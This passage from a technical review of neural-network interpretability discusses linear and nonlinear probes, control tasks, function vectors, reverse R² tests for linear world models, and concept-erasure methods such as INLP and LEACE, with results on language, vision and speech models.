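The nonlinear probe also had to beat a control based on a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Nadaf gave each word a random label from the same task, so that "banana" might be labelled "green" in every prompt where it appears, and trained a second probe of the same design on these labels. Nadaf then tested each probe on words that were not in its training data. If the control does as well as the real probe, the real probe's score doesn't depend on any link between the activation and the answer. Nadaf therefore required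 the real probe to score at least 5 percentage points higher than the control.

The table shows some of the results as fractions of prompts. Its last column gives the accuracy of function vectors, which are explained below.

| Model and task | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe | Control | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, instruction-tuned: first letter | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Llama, base: capital | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
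| Llama, base: first letter | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned: colour | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma, base: colour | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, base: past tense | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The control matters most for the colours of objects. The nonlinear probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but the task has only about eight common answers. A probe that ignores the activation and always lists the usual colours will nearly always include the right one among its ten guesses. The control probes did this and scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so Nadaf rejected all six results.

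Rejecting a result does not show that the information is absent. With about eight possible answers and ten guesses, this test can't distinguish a probe that reads colours from one that doesn't. The logit lens did find the right colour in three of the six models, including the base version of Gemma. The nonlinear probe also scored zero on some tasks where the logit lens was nearly perfect, such as past tenses in Mistral, probably because almost every verb has its own past tense, so the right answers for the test words never appeared among the training labels. "Readable by none of the three" therefore describes only how these decoders performed under this scoring method.

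The nonlinear probe's five successes don't prove nonlinear coding either, because Nadaf did not try an ordinary linear probe with freely chosen weights. The restricted tuned lens can't mix entries, so the first letters in Gemma might still lie along directions that an ordinary linear probe could read.

Nadaf mainly studied function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to the activations often makes a model perform the task. This worked for at least 10% of prompts in ten of the eleven pairs where the logit lens had failed. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation, not the answer itself. Applying the output matrix to even very effective vectors produced meaningless lists of tokens, which supports this conclusion.

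The size of the gap between steering and reading is less certain. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token scores. Yet for capitals in the base version of Llama, steering with function vectors produced the right answer up to 88% of the time, while the lens found it for at most 8% of prompts at any layer, even after steering. Some of the gap probably comes from scoring, because a steered response counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

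The results also seem to conflict with Billa's finding that the logit lens predicts where steering works. Across 24 controlled concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. But Billa's vectors were differences between prompts with one particular answer and prompts with other answers, and Billa measured success by the probability of that answer as the next token. A vector that points towards an answer should work best where the answer can already be decoded with the output matrix. A function vector can work much earlier, because later layers can still compute something from it.

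### Regions with their own subspaces

Instead of transforming the whole space, an analyst can divide it into regions and use a different linear subspace in each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k span its local subspace, z holds the activation's coordinates in that subspace, and ε is independent noise in each entry.

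To read an activation, one first calculates how probable it is that each region produced it. For the chosen region, the best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μ_k),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. If the noise is equal in all entries and very small, W_kẑ is simply the orthogonal projection of h − μ_k onto the local subspace. The readout within a region is therefore linear apart from the subtraction of the centre, and the nonlinearity lies in choosing the region.

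This is enough to solve the exclusive-or problem. Suppose one region is centred at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and each has a vertical line as its subspace. A positive local coordinate then means that x and y match in the first region and differ in the second. No single global projection can express this reversal.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million unlabelled activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten local dimensions each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for uses of the word "National", where local directions separated contexts such as sports leagues and government committees. Others were broad, such as one for genres of fiction. Larger concepts often spanned several regions. A language model classified 61% of regions sampled from the 8,000-region mixtures as sharing a theme with at least one of their three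 nearest neighbours.

They also tested whether parts of the mixture could be used to change specific information, such as a city's continent or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. This step did use labels, to select the relevant centres and local directions. Average accuracy over eight combinations of model and task was about 72%, compared with 65% for principal components and 63% for sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, the centres alone were enough to change a city's continent, country and language. For the position of the right answer, removing the local directions reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%.

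However, a supervised method that learns one global linear subspace for each variable averaged 77% and did better in six of the eight cases. The mixtures are useful for finding structure without labels, but these results are not evidence that the tested variables need a nonlinear representation.

### Has anyone found a nonlinear variable in a language model?

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable through a nonlinear representation. They use "causal variable" to mean a quantity in a proposed algorithm that an analyst can set inside the network, with the effects the algorithm predicts. The onion codes don't count because Csordás and colleagues trained their small networks specifically to repeat sequences, and Othello-GPT isn't a pretrained large language model either.

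The curved paths that Wurgaft and colleagues studied come closer to an example of information that needs a nonlinear transformation, since moving activations along them has orderly effects in a pretrained model. But an analyst can still set the weekday by replacing the activation's projection onto a linear subspace. The curve describes which points of that subspace the model normally uses. Nadaf's nonlinear probes show at most that information is readable, because Nadaf did not use them to change anything.

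Only Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, claims a direct counterexample: a nonlinear feature that governs refusals in two chat models and that a linear map trained in the same way failed to capture. However, the linear map was limited to one dimension, and some concepts, such as the weekdays, fit in a plane but not on a line. Kim's main results also lack a test on an untrained network, which would help show whether the model contained the feature or the nonlinear map created it. Kim's result therefore challenges the statement by Geiger and colleagues, but overturning it would require comparing the nonlinear map with larger linear subspaces and adding the untrained-network test.

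## Does an accurate readout show how the model represents a concept?

Even if a linear probe predicts a concept almost perfectly on new inputs, the network may not have learned the concept, and may not organise its activations around it. A linear probe can often read a concept from a network whose weights are still random. In a trained network, the concept may still account for only a tiny share of the variation in the activations.

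### Readouts from random networks

In the exclusive-or example, no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y separates the matching pairs from the others. If x and y first pass through a dozen ReLU neurons with random weights and constants, the neurons compute enough different functions of x and y that the four points no longer lie in a plane. A probe can then almost always separate the two classes with a threshold on a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, even though the neurons were never trained to detect matching pairs.

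The same argument works for concepts with continuous values. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The trained second layer is therefore a linear probe on random neurons.

Let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a neuron with random weights ω for the input x. We can write many smooth functions z(x) as an average over all the neurons that could have been drawn:

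z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ_ω(x),

where β(ω) is the weight that the function gives to neuron ω. An actual network has only d of these neurons, but a probe can use the average over that sample:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ)ψ_ωᵢ(x).

The readout becomes more accurate as the number of neurons, d, grows, just as an opinion poll does with a larger sample. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a neuron can have and R is the root-mean-square of the weights β. Doubling the number of neurons halves this bound. Their proof builds on earlier work such as *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, in which Rahimi and Recht (2008) also accounted for the number of labelled examples available.

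Many neurons may be required, because R can be very large for functions that change abruptly. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that even a linear target can require many random features. If the neurons are linear, r of them can only provide readout directions within a random r-dimensional subspace of the input. With half as many neurons as input dimensions, about half of the target direction's squared length typically lies outside that subspace.

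Still, random networks can support good readouts in practice. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier sorting photographs into 1,000 classes was right 3.4% of the time using about 150,000 pixel values, and 10.3% of the time using 4,096 features from untrained networks.

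Language models need the same comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual entries of the activations of three language models, and repeated the search on copies with random weights. The random copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained models 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random layers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features from a GPT-2 with random weights can also score highly on automatic tests of interpretability. The problem is worse if the analyst first fits a flexible nonlinear map to the activations.

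### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can identify a word from its activation, it can learn the word's usual part of speech from the training labels, even if the network doesn't represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with the kind of control that Nadaf later adapted. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The random tags were about as common as the real ones, but the network could not have learned them, so a probe had to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

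The table shows their results, as percentages, for the first layer of ELMo. The restricted versions pass the activation through only 10 dimensions or hidden units.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

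The larger MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags could therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Restricting either probe barely affected its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a common training method that switches off random entries, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

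An MLP was the most accurate probe at identifying which word another word depends on, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity. They suggest that simpler probes could not extract some of the information about syntax.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compared linear probes for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's second layer and on an untrained recurrent network that received the same word embeddings. The probes differed clearly in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task where each word is assigned a random tag. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Accuracy on the real task was 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing. Words are easier to identify from the untrained network, so a probe can rely on memorised tags. On ELMo's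 second layer, it has to rely more on other information, presumably grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise the tags of the training words and guess the most common tag for all other words. This means the two tasks that selectivity compares differ in other ways besides whether the network could have learned them.

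Analysts can partly answer this question by controlling for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' probability of ranking a successful case above an unsuccessful one exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone cannot explain.

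However, a control task tests only what the probe can learn by itself. The untrained recurrent network also had a selectivity of about 20 points, so passing the test doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Nor does it show how much of the activation the concept occupies.

### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues compare two kinds of network that support equally accurate linear probes. In the first, which they call a linear world model, the chosen concepts, or factors, account for most of the variation in the activations. The second, which they call a kernel machine, computes many nonlinear features of its input, and the factors happen to be readable from these features but explain little of their variation. The name comes from a family of methods that make linear predictions from large sets of nonlinear features.

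Let z be the list of factor values for an input, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated. A network is a linear world model of these factors if its activations have the form

h = Wz + c + ε,

where W is a matrix, c is a constant vector and ε is everything else in the activation. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the factors, and its total variance must be at most σ² times that of Wz. A smaller σ² makes the condition stricter. Despite the name, the definition does not require the network to predict how the world behaves.

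We can picture all the possible values of two factors as a square grid. A linear world model places this grid on an almost flat sheet in activation space, while a kernel machine may place it on a strongly curved surface. Projecting the curved surface onto the right plane can still give a perfect grid, because the projection discards the curvature.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to tell these cases apart. The first is to predict the activations from the factors. An ordinary probe does the opposite, and its R², the share of the factors' variance that it explains, is the forward R². The reverse R² is

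R²_rev = 1 − average of ‖h − (Wz + c)‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and linear regression chooses W and c. This is the share of the activations' total variance that the factors explain linearly.

Suppose two independent factors occupy two entries of a 100-dimensional activation, and the other 98 entries are unrelated to them. If every entry has a variance of 1, the factors can be predicted perfectly from the activation (forward R² = 1), but they explain only 2/100 of the activation's variance (reverse R² = 0.02). Reverse R² is computed over the whole activation, so it would also count copies of the factors outside the probe's subspace.

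Muzellec and Kar introduced this test to compare vision networks with the brain. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears and chairs, according to York University's announcement of their study, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The networks' activations predicted the recorded neurons' activity fairly well, but the neurons' activity predicted many of the networks' features less well. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), they report that predictions between two monkeys' brains worked about equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry was not just a general property of neural recordings.

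The raw reverse R² can be misleading, because the score it could reach depends on how widely the activations vary. If the factors vary in r independent directions, Wz can't vary in more than r dimensions. No r-dimensional subspace holds more variance than the first r principal components. This gives the ceiling

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. In the 100-dimensional example all of them are 1, so the ceiling is also 0.02. The two factors explain as much of the variance as any two factors could. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report R²_rev divided by C_r alongside the raw value.

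The second test, spectral concentration, measures whether the activations' main directions of variance follow the factors. It keeps the first r principal components, rescales each to a variance of 1 and calculates the reverse R². This gives the share of a component's variance that the factors explain, averaged over the r components. The third test trains a probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another, for example to images drawn in a different style. High scores don't prove that the network is a linear world model of the chosen factors, though low scores can rule it out.

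### Weight decay in a small network

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on small networks with known factors. They drew two random numbers between −1 and 1, computed 256 randomly chosen cosine functions of them, and passed the results through a two-layer ReLU network. They left the weights of one version random and trained two others, together with a linear readout, to recover the original numbers. One of the trained versions used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

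The random network's forward R² was close to 1 once it had about 100 neurons per layer. With 1,024 neurons per layer, its reverse R² was only about 0.2. Both trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000, but reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with weight decay and 0.78 for the one trained without it.

This is probably because low-variance directions require large readout weights. If a factor has a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, the readout must multiply it by 10 to restore it to 1. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours putting the factors along the directions with the most variance. In the network with weight decay, two principal components held 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in the random network.

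Both trained networks could output the factors equally well, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.99 reflects the pressure of training, not how well they learned the task. The other tests were also less reliable in wide networks. Spectral concentration in the random networks rose from 0.16 with 4 neurons per layer to 0.71 with 1,024. Probes trained on the central part of the square and tested near its edges did nearly as well on wide random networks as on trained ones.

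### Trained and untrained vision models

The main experiment uses DINOv3-B/16, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. It cuts an image into patches and produces a 768-dimensional vector for each patch, plus one for an extra token, called CLS, that summarises the whole image. Kutluozen and colleagues analysed the CLS vector and the average of the patch vectors separately, and compared each with the same vector from an untrained copy of the model.

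They generated 20,000 drawings, each with four people and two animals. Half are set underwater and half in the American West, but both sets use the same range of layouts. The factors are each figure's horizontal position and depth, 12 in total. In each pair of values below, the first is for the trained network and the second is for the untrained one.

| Test | CLS vector | Averaged patches |
|---|---|---|
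| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 / 0.33 | 0.82 / 0.26 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.59 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.05 |
| Cross-style correlation, fixed penalty | – | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| Cross-style correlation, tuned penalty | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.15 |

The penalty in the table is the ridge regression penalty, which discourages large probe weights. The untrained networks' features have 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty restricts it more. Choosing the penalty separately for each network raises the untrained CLS score from 0.33 to 0.66. Much of the apparent effect of training on forward R² therefore came from using a fixed penalty.

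Reverse R² does not depend on the penalty in this way, and the trained network's score is roughly eight to ten times that of the untrained one. Training also moved the information about positions towards the main directions of variance. In the underwater scenes, 17 principal components of the trained CLS vector contained 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with 55 to 59 components in untrained networks. The trained network is still far from a linear world model of the 12 positions, which explain less than a fifth of the variance in its CLS vector.

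The untrained network did worst on the animals, which are small. The result was similar for an earlier set of drawings, each showing a single face. Probes read the face's position, size and skin colour equally well from the untrained and trained networks, with an R² above 0.85. For the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 without training and 0.67 to 0.99 with it. Random features seem to preserve large differences between images but lose small ones.

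### Transfer to another style

Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer test as the strongest evidence that training changed how the network represents position. With averaged patches and a fixed penalty, the correlation between predicted and true positions within the same style was 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23, but the gap between the networks barely changed. A direction that tracks position in both underwater and western scenes is unlikely to depend on details of one style.

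A correlation ignores errors of scale, though. When the researchers applied probes on the CLS vector to the other style without adjustment, R² was −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. After they rescaled the predictions using half the images in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. The probes ordered positions in the new style roughly correctly, but a probe trained on underwater scenes would not be usable for detecting positions in western ones.

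The result also varied between models. For CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, the cross-style correlation rose from 0.31 before training to 0.34 after. For ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, it fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

### High scores without learning

Reverse R² can also be higher for the untrained network. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of single objects pictured against plain backgrounds, probes on the trained and untrained versions of DINOv3 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.67 for the untrained network and 0.11 for the trained one.

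In such simple pictures, factors like position, size and colour account for most of the differences between pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network that roughly preserves its input can also score highly. Photographs of celebrities, which vary in many more ways, gave results closer to those for the drawn scenes. For 40 attributes of the photographs, the trained networks reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

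The score also depends on which numbers describe each factor. Kutluozen and colleagues normally described a factor whose values form a circle by its sine and cosine. When they used a single number instead, with the same networks and images, the trained DINOv3 went from scoring 0.56 below the untrained network on 3D Shapes to 0.08 above it.

For example, suppose an activation contains only the weekday's position on a circle. If we number the days from 1 to 7, the reverse R² is only 0.33, because a straight line fits a circle poorly. It rises to 1 if we instead describe each day by its two coordinates on the circle. A low score may therefore mean that the network represents a concept along a curve that the analyst's labels don't match, in which case the analyst may need better labels, as with the colours of Othello pieces.

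### Low-variance concepts

In a network that represents many concepts, each one can explain only a small share of the variance. If 500 independent concepts contribute equally, the reverse R² for any one of them is 0.002. We should expect a small share in a general-purpose vision model, which has to represent far more than the positions of six figures. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore don't expect such models to be linear world models of factors that a researcher happens to choose. Of the three sizes of DINOv3 they tested, the largest allowed a more accurate readout of the positions than the smallest (forward R² of 0.91 versus 0.86), but the positions explained a smaller share of its variance (reverse R² of 0.17 versus 0.26).

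Superposition can also make forward probes fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, as Garg and colleagues do. Accurate probing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation. Kutluozen and colleagues agree that their own tests undervalue superposed concepts.

A network can also use a concept that accounts for little of the variance in its activations, because a later layer can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. The earlier example of a network that learned an easy and a hard property showed this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, which used essentially the same regression as reverse R², also found that the easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it.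 It grew fastest while the network was learning the hard property. The extra variance did not improve the network's performance on the easy task, and a linear probe could already read the easy property with at least 98% accuracy before training.

Kutluozen and colleagues still care about the variation that a probe discards because it may affect what the network does with unfamiliar inputs or new combinations of factors. They predict that when a representation fails their tests, changing activations along a probe's direction will work on familiar inputs but less well on unfamiliar ones. They did not test this prediction, and their experiments cover only vision models and small simulated networks.

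## Is a concept contained in one subspace and nowhere else?

Even a perfect readout from one subspace doesn't rule out equally good readouts from others. In the first section's network with activations (c, c, n), the subject's number c can be read from either of the first two axes or from the diagonal between them. Many other lines work too. Projecting the first two entries, (c, c), onto a line at an angle θ to the first axis gives the coordinate

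c(cos θ + sin θ),

which reveals c on every line except the one along (1, −1). An analyst looking for a line from which c is readable could end up with almost any line in the plane.

The lines differ in what remains after we remove them. Removing the line at 30° leaves 0.37c along the perpendicular line, and a new probe can read c from there just as well when there is no noise. Only removing the diagonal removes c completely. An analyst who claims that a subspace contains a concept therefore also has to test its complement, the part of the activation that the projection drops.

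### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures of whether a concept is contained in one subspace and nowhere else. Given a subspace for one concept, such as gender, they train linear probes for that concept and a second one, such as profession, on both the subspace and its complement.

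| Measure | Definition | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept, from its subspace | Accuracy from the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing the most common class |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept, from the complement | Accuracy of always guessing the most common class | Accuracy from the whole activation |
| Purity | Error rate for the other concept, from the subspace | Error rate of always guessing the most common class | Error rate from the whole activation |
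| Interference | Error rate for the other concept, from the complement | Error rate from the whole activation | Error rate of always guessing the most common class |

Naowarat and colleagues call a concept contained if retention is high and leakage is low. They call its subspace disentangled from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low. But low leakage means little if a probe can barely decode the concept from the whole activation, and no subspace can fully disentangle two concepts that are themselves entangled.

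They also use separate datasets for finding the subspace, training the probes and testing them. Earlier researchers often used the same data for the first two steps, which hides any failure of the subspace to generalise.

### Classifiers and null-space projection

The usual way to find a concept's subspace is to train a classifier. Logistic regression learns a vector of weights for each class, and these vectors span a subspace. Retention should be high because training favours weights that separate the classes. But erasure has to remove every source of information about the concept, and a classifier can work well using only one.

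Suppose activations have the form (c + e, c + t), where e is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and t is an unrelated property of the sentence with a standard deviation of 1. If e and t are both normally distributed, the best classifier weights the two entries in the ratio (100, 1) and reads c almost perfectly. Removing the direction of those weights from the activations leaves little more than the second entry, c + t, from which a new probe can still read c with 84% accuracy.

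In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deal with the remaining information by repeating the procedure. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier and projects the activations onto the null space of its weights, so that the classifier gives every activation the same scores. It then repeats both steps on the projected activations until new classifiers do no better than guessing the most common class.

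This can remove far more than the concept. In the example, a second round deletes the remaining dimension and t along with it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 rounds of INLP, used to erase 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The paper's own method deleted 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection, which removes the difference between the class averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

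Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender in word embeddings spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. The later results suggest that this number is due more to INLP than to the embeddings.

### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average activation.

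One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. If the classes have the same average activation, they therefore have the same average scores. The theorem concerns convex loss functions, for which replacing varying scores with their average never increases the expected loss. The classifier therefore does at least as well by giving every input those average scores, so using the activation doesn't improve its predictions.

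Erasing a concept in this sense means removing every direction along which the class averages differ. For k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions, hence the 17 dimensions for 18 tags. Many projections do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. For two classes whose averages differ by the vector δ, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

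where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of all the activations. The fraction estimates how much of δ the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. For any number of classes,

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened differences between class averages. LEACE thus whitens the activation, picks out the part that distinguishes the classes, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. In the original coordinates this is an oblique projection.

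In the example, δ points along (1, 1). LEACE estimates c with the classifier's weights, (100, 1), and subtracts the estimate from both entries, which leaves approximately (0, t). This removes the concept and keeps the unrelated property. Orthogonal projection would also make the class averages equal, but its mean squared change is 2.51, compared with 2.02 for LEACE.

LEACE reads a concept with one set of directions and removes it along another. Its reading weights span the same subspace as those of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older classifier that assumes every class has the same covariance. The directions it removes are the differences between class averages.

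*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their averages are equal, so the guarantee is narrower than "no linear trace" suggests. Suppose that along some direction every plural subject has the coordinate 0, while 90% of singular subjects have −1 and the other 10% have 9. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained with a convex loss gains nothing from this coordinate. But if there are equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of them correctly.

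The averages must also match within the group of inputs that matters. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a method can hide gender across a whole dataset of biographies even though a classifier can still detect it in the nurses' biographies.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues tested these methods on short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector. The table shows results in percentages. Purity and interference refer to errors in predicting profession in the rows for gender, and to errors in predicting gender in the rows for profession.

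| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| *Gender, best value* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| *Gender, worst value* | 53.5 | 99.1 | 25.3 | 70.0 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
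| *Profession, best value* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| *Profession, worst value* | 30.0 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 46.5 |

Both methods found subspaces from which probes could read gender almost perfectly, so retention alone gives no reason to prefer either subspace. (Some scores slightly exceed the "best" value because probes with fewer dimensions generalise better.) But a new probe was still 98.7% accurate after the logistic regression subspace was removed.

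Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain redundant information about gender. High leakage alone would not prove this, because it can also result from removing a reading vector instead of the direction along which the network adds the feature. In the earlier two-feature example, r₁ reads feature 1 exactly, but removing r₁ by orthogonal projection leaves a mixture of both features. If feature 1 is 1 or −1 and feature 2 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a probe can still read feature 1 from this mixture with 79% accuracy, even though the activations contain no second copy of it.

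Their other results strengthen the case for redundancy. Gender could also be read with 99.1% accuracy after orthogonal projection onto the difference between the class averages, but with only 58.6% accuracy after that line was removed. This line must therefore differ from the one logistic regression found, and gender is almost perfectly readable from both.

The remaining figures fit the formula for LEACE. For profession, LEACE had the same retention and purity as LDA, and the same leakage as an orthogonal projection that removed the same differences between class averages.

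The disentanglement scores depend on which concept's subspace is removed. Removing the gender subspace barely affected predictions of profession, which suggests that the two are separate. But removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender subspace has only one dimension, so it can't hold much information about 28 professions, while the profession subspace has 27 and can easily include some information about gender. The proportion of women also varies between professions, so the average activations for different professions probably differ partly because of gender.

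Fine-tuning BERT to predict professions made the subspace even less unique. A probe could then read profession from a random 28-dimensional subspace with 84.1% accuracy, the same as from the whole activation. After removal of that random subspace, a probe could still read profession from the rest of the activation with 84.2% accuracy. LEACE still reduced the probe's accuracy to 38.0%, but no longer to the 30.0% achieved by always guessing the most common profession.

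### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues also studied HuBERT, a transformer trained on unlabelled speech, which represents short stretches of audio as 768-dimensional vectors. They looked for subspaces for 39 phones (the individual sounds of speech) and for speaker identity. They estimated the subspaces from 40 people's speech, then trained and tested the probes on speech from 40 other people.

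The LEACE subspace predicted phones with 82.6% accuracy (retention), close to the 87.8% from the whole activation. The rest of the activation predicted them with 29.6% accuracy (leakage), compared with 85.6% when logistic regression was used to find the subspace. Always guessing the most common phone would be right only 7.8% of the time, so a good deal of phone information remained outside the LEACE subspace, although Naowarat and colleagues describe the phones as strongly contained. Removing the phone subspace hardly affected predictions of the speaker. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to fit it.

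Speakers were much harder to isolate than phones. LEACE's 40-dimensional subspace retained 48.9% accuracy, compared with 79.9% from the whole activation, and leakage was higher than retention, at 54.4%. This is because every dataset contains the same 39 phones but different voices. Forty people can't show all the ways voices differ, so new speakers also differ along directions that the method never removed. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same speakers they used for the probes, leakage fell to chance.

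They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and allowed it to have more dimensions. Purity and interference here are error rates for phones.

| Speakers used for the subspace | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
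| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| *Best value* | | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Using more speakers reduced leakage, but the subspace had to cover most of the space to contain speaker identity. At 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, leakage was within one percentage point of guessing, but the "speaker subspace" also contained nearly everything a linear probe can use to recognise phones. Calling it the place where HuBERT represents speakers would be very uninformative, since it leaves out only 68 dimensions.

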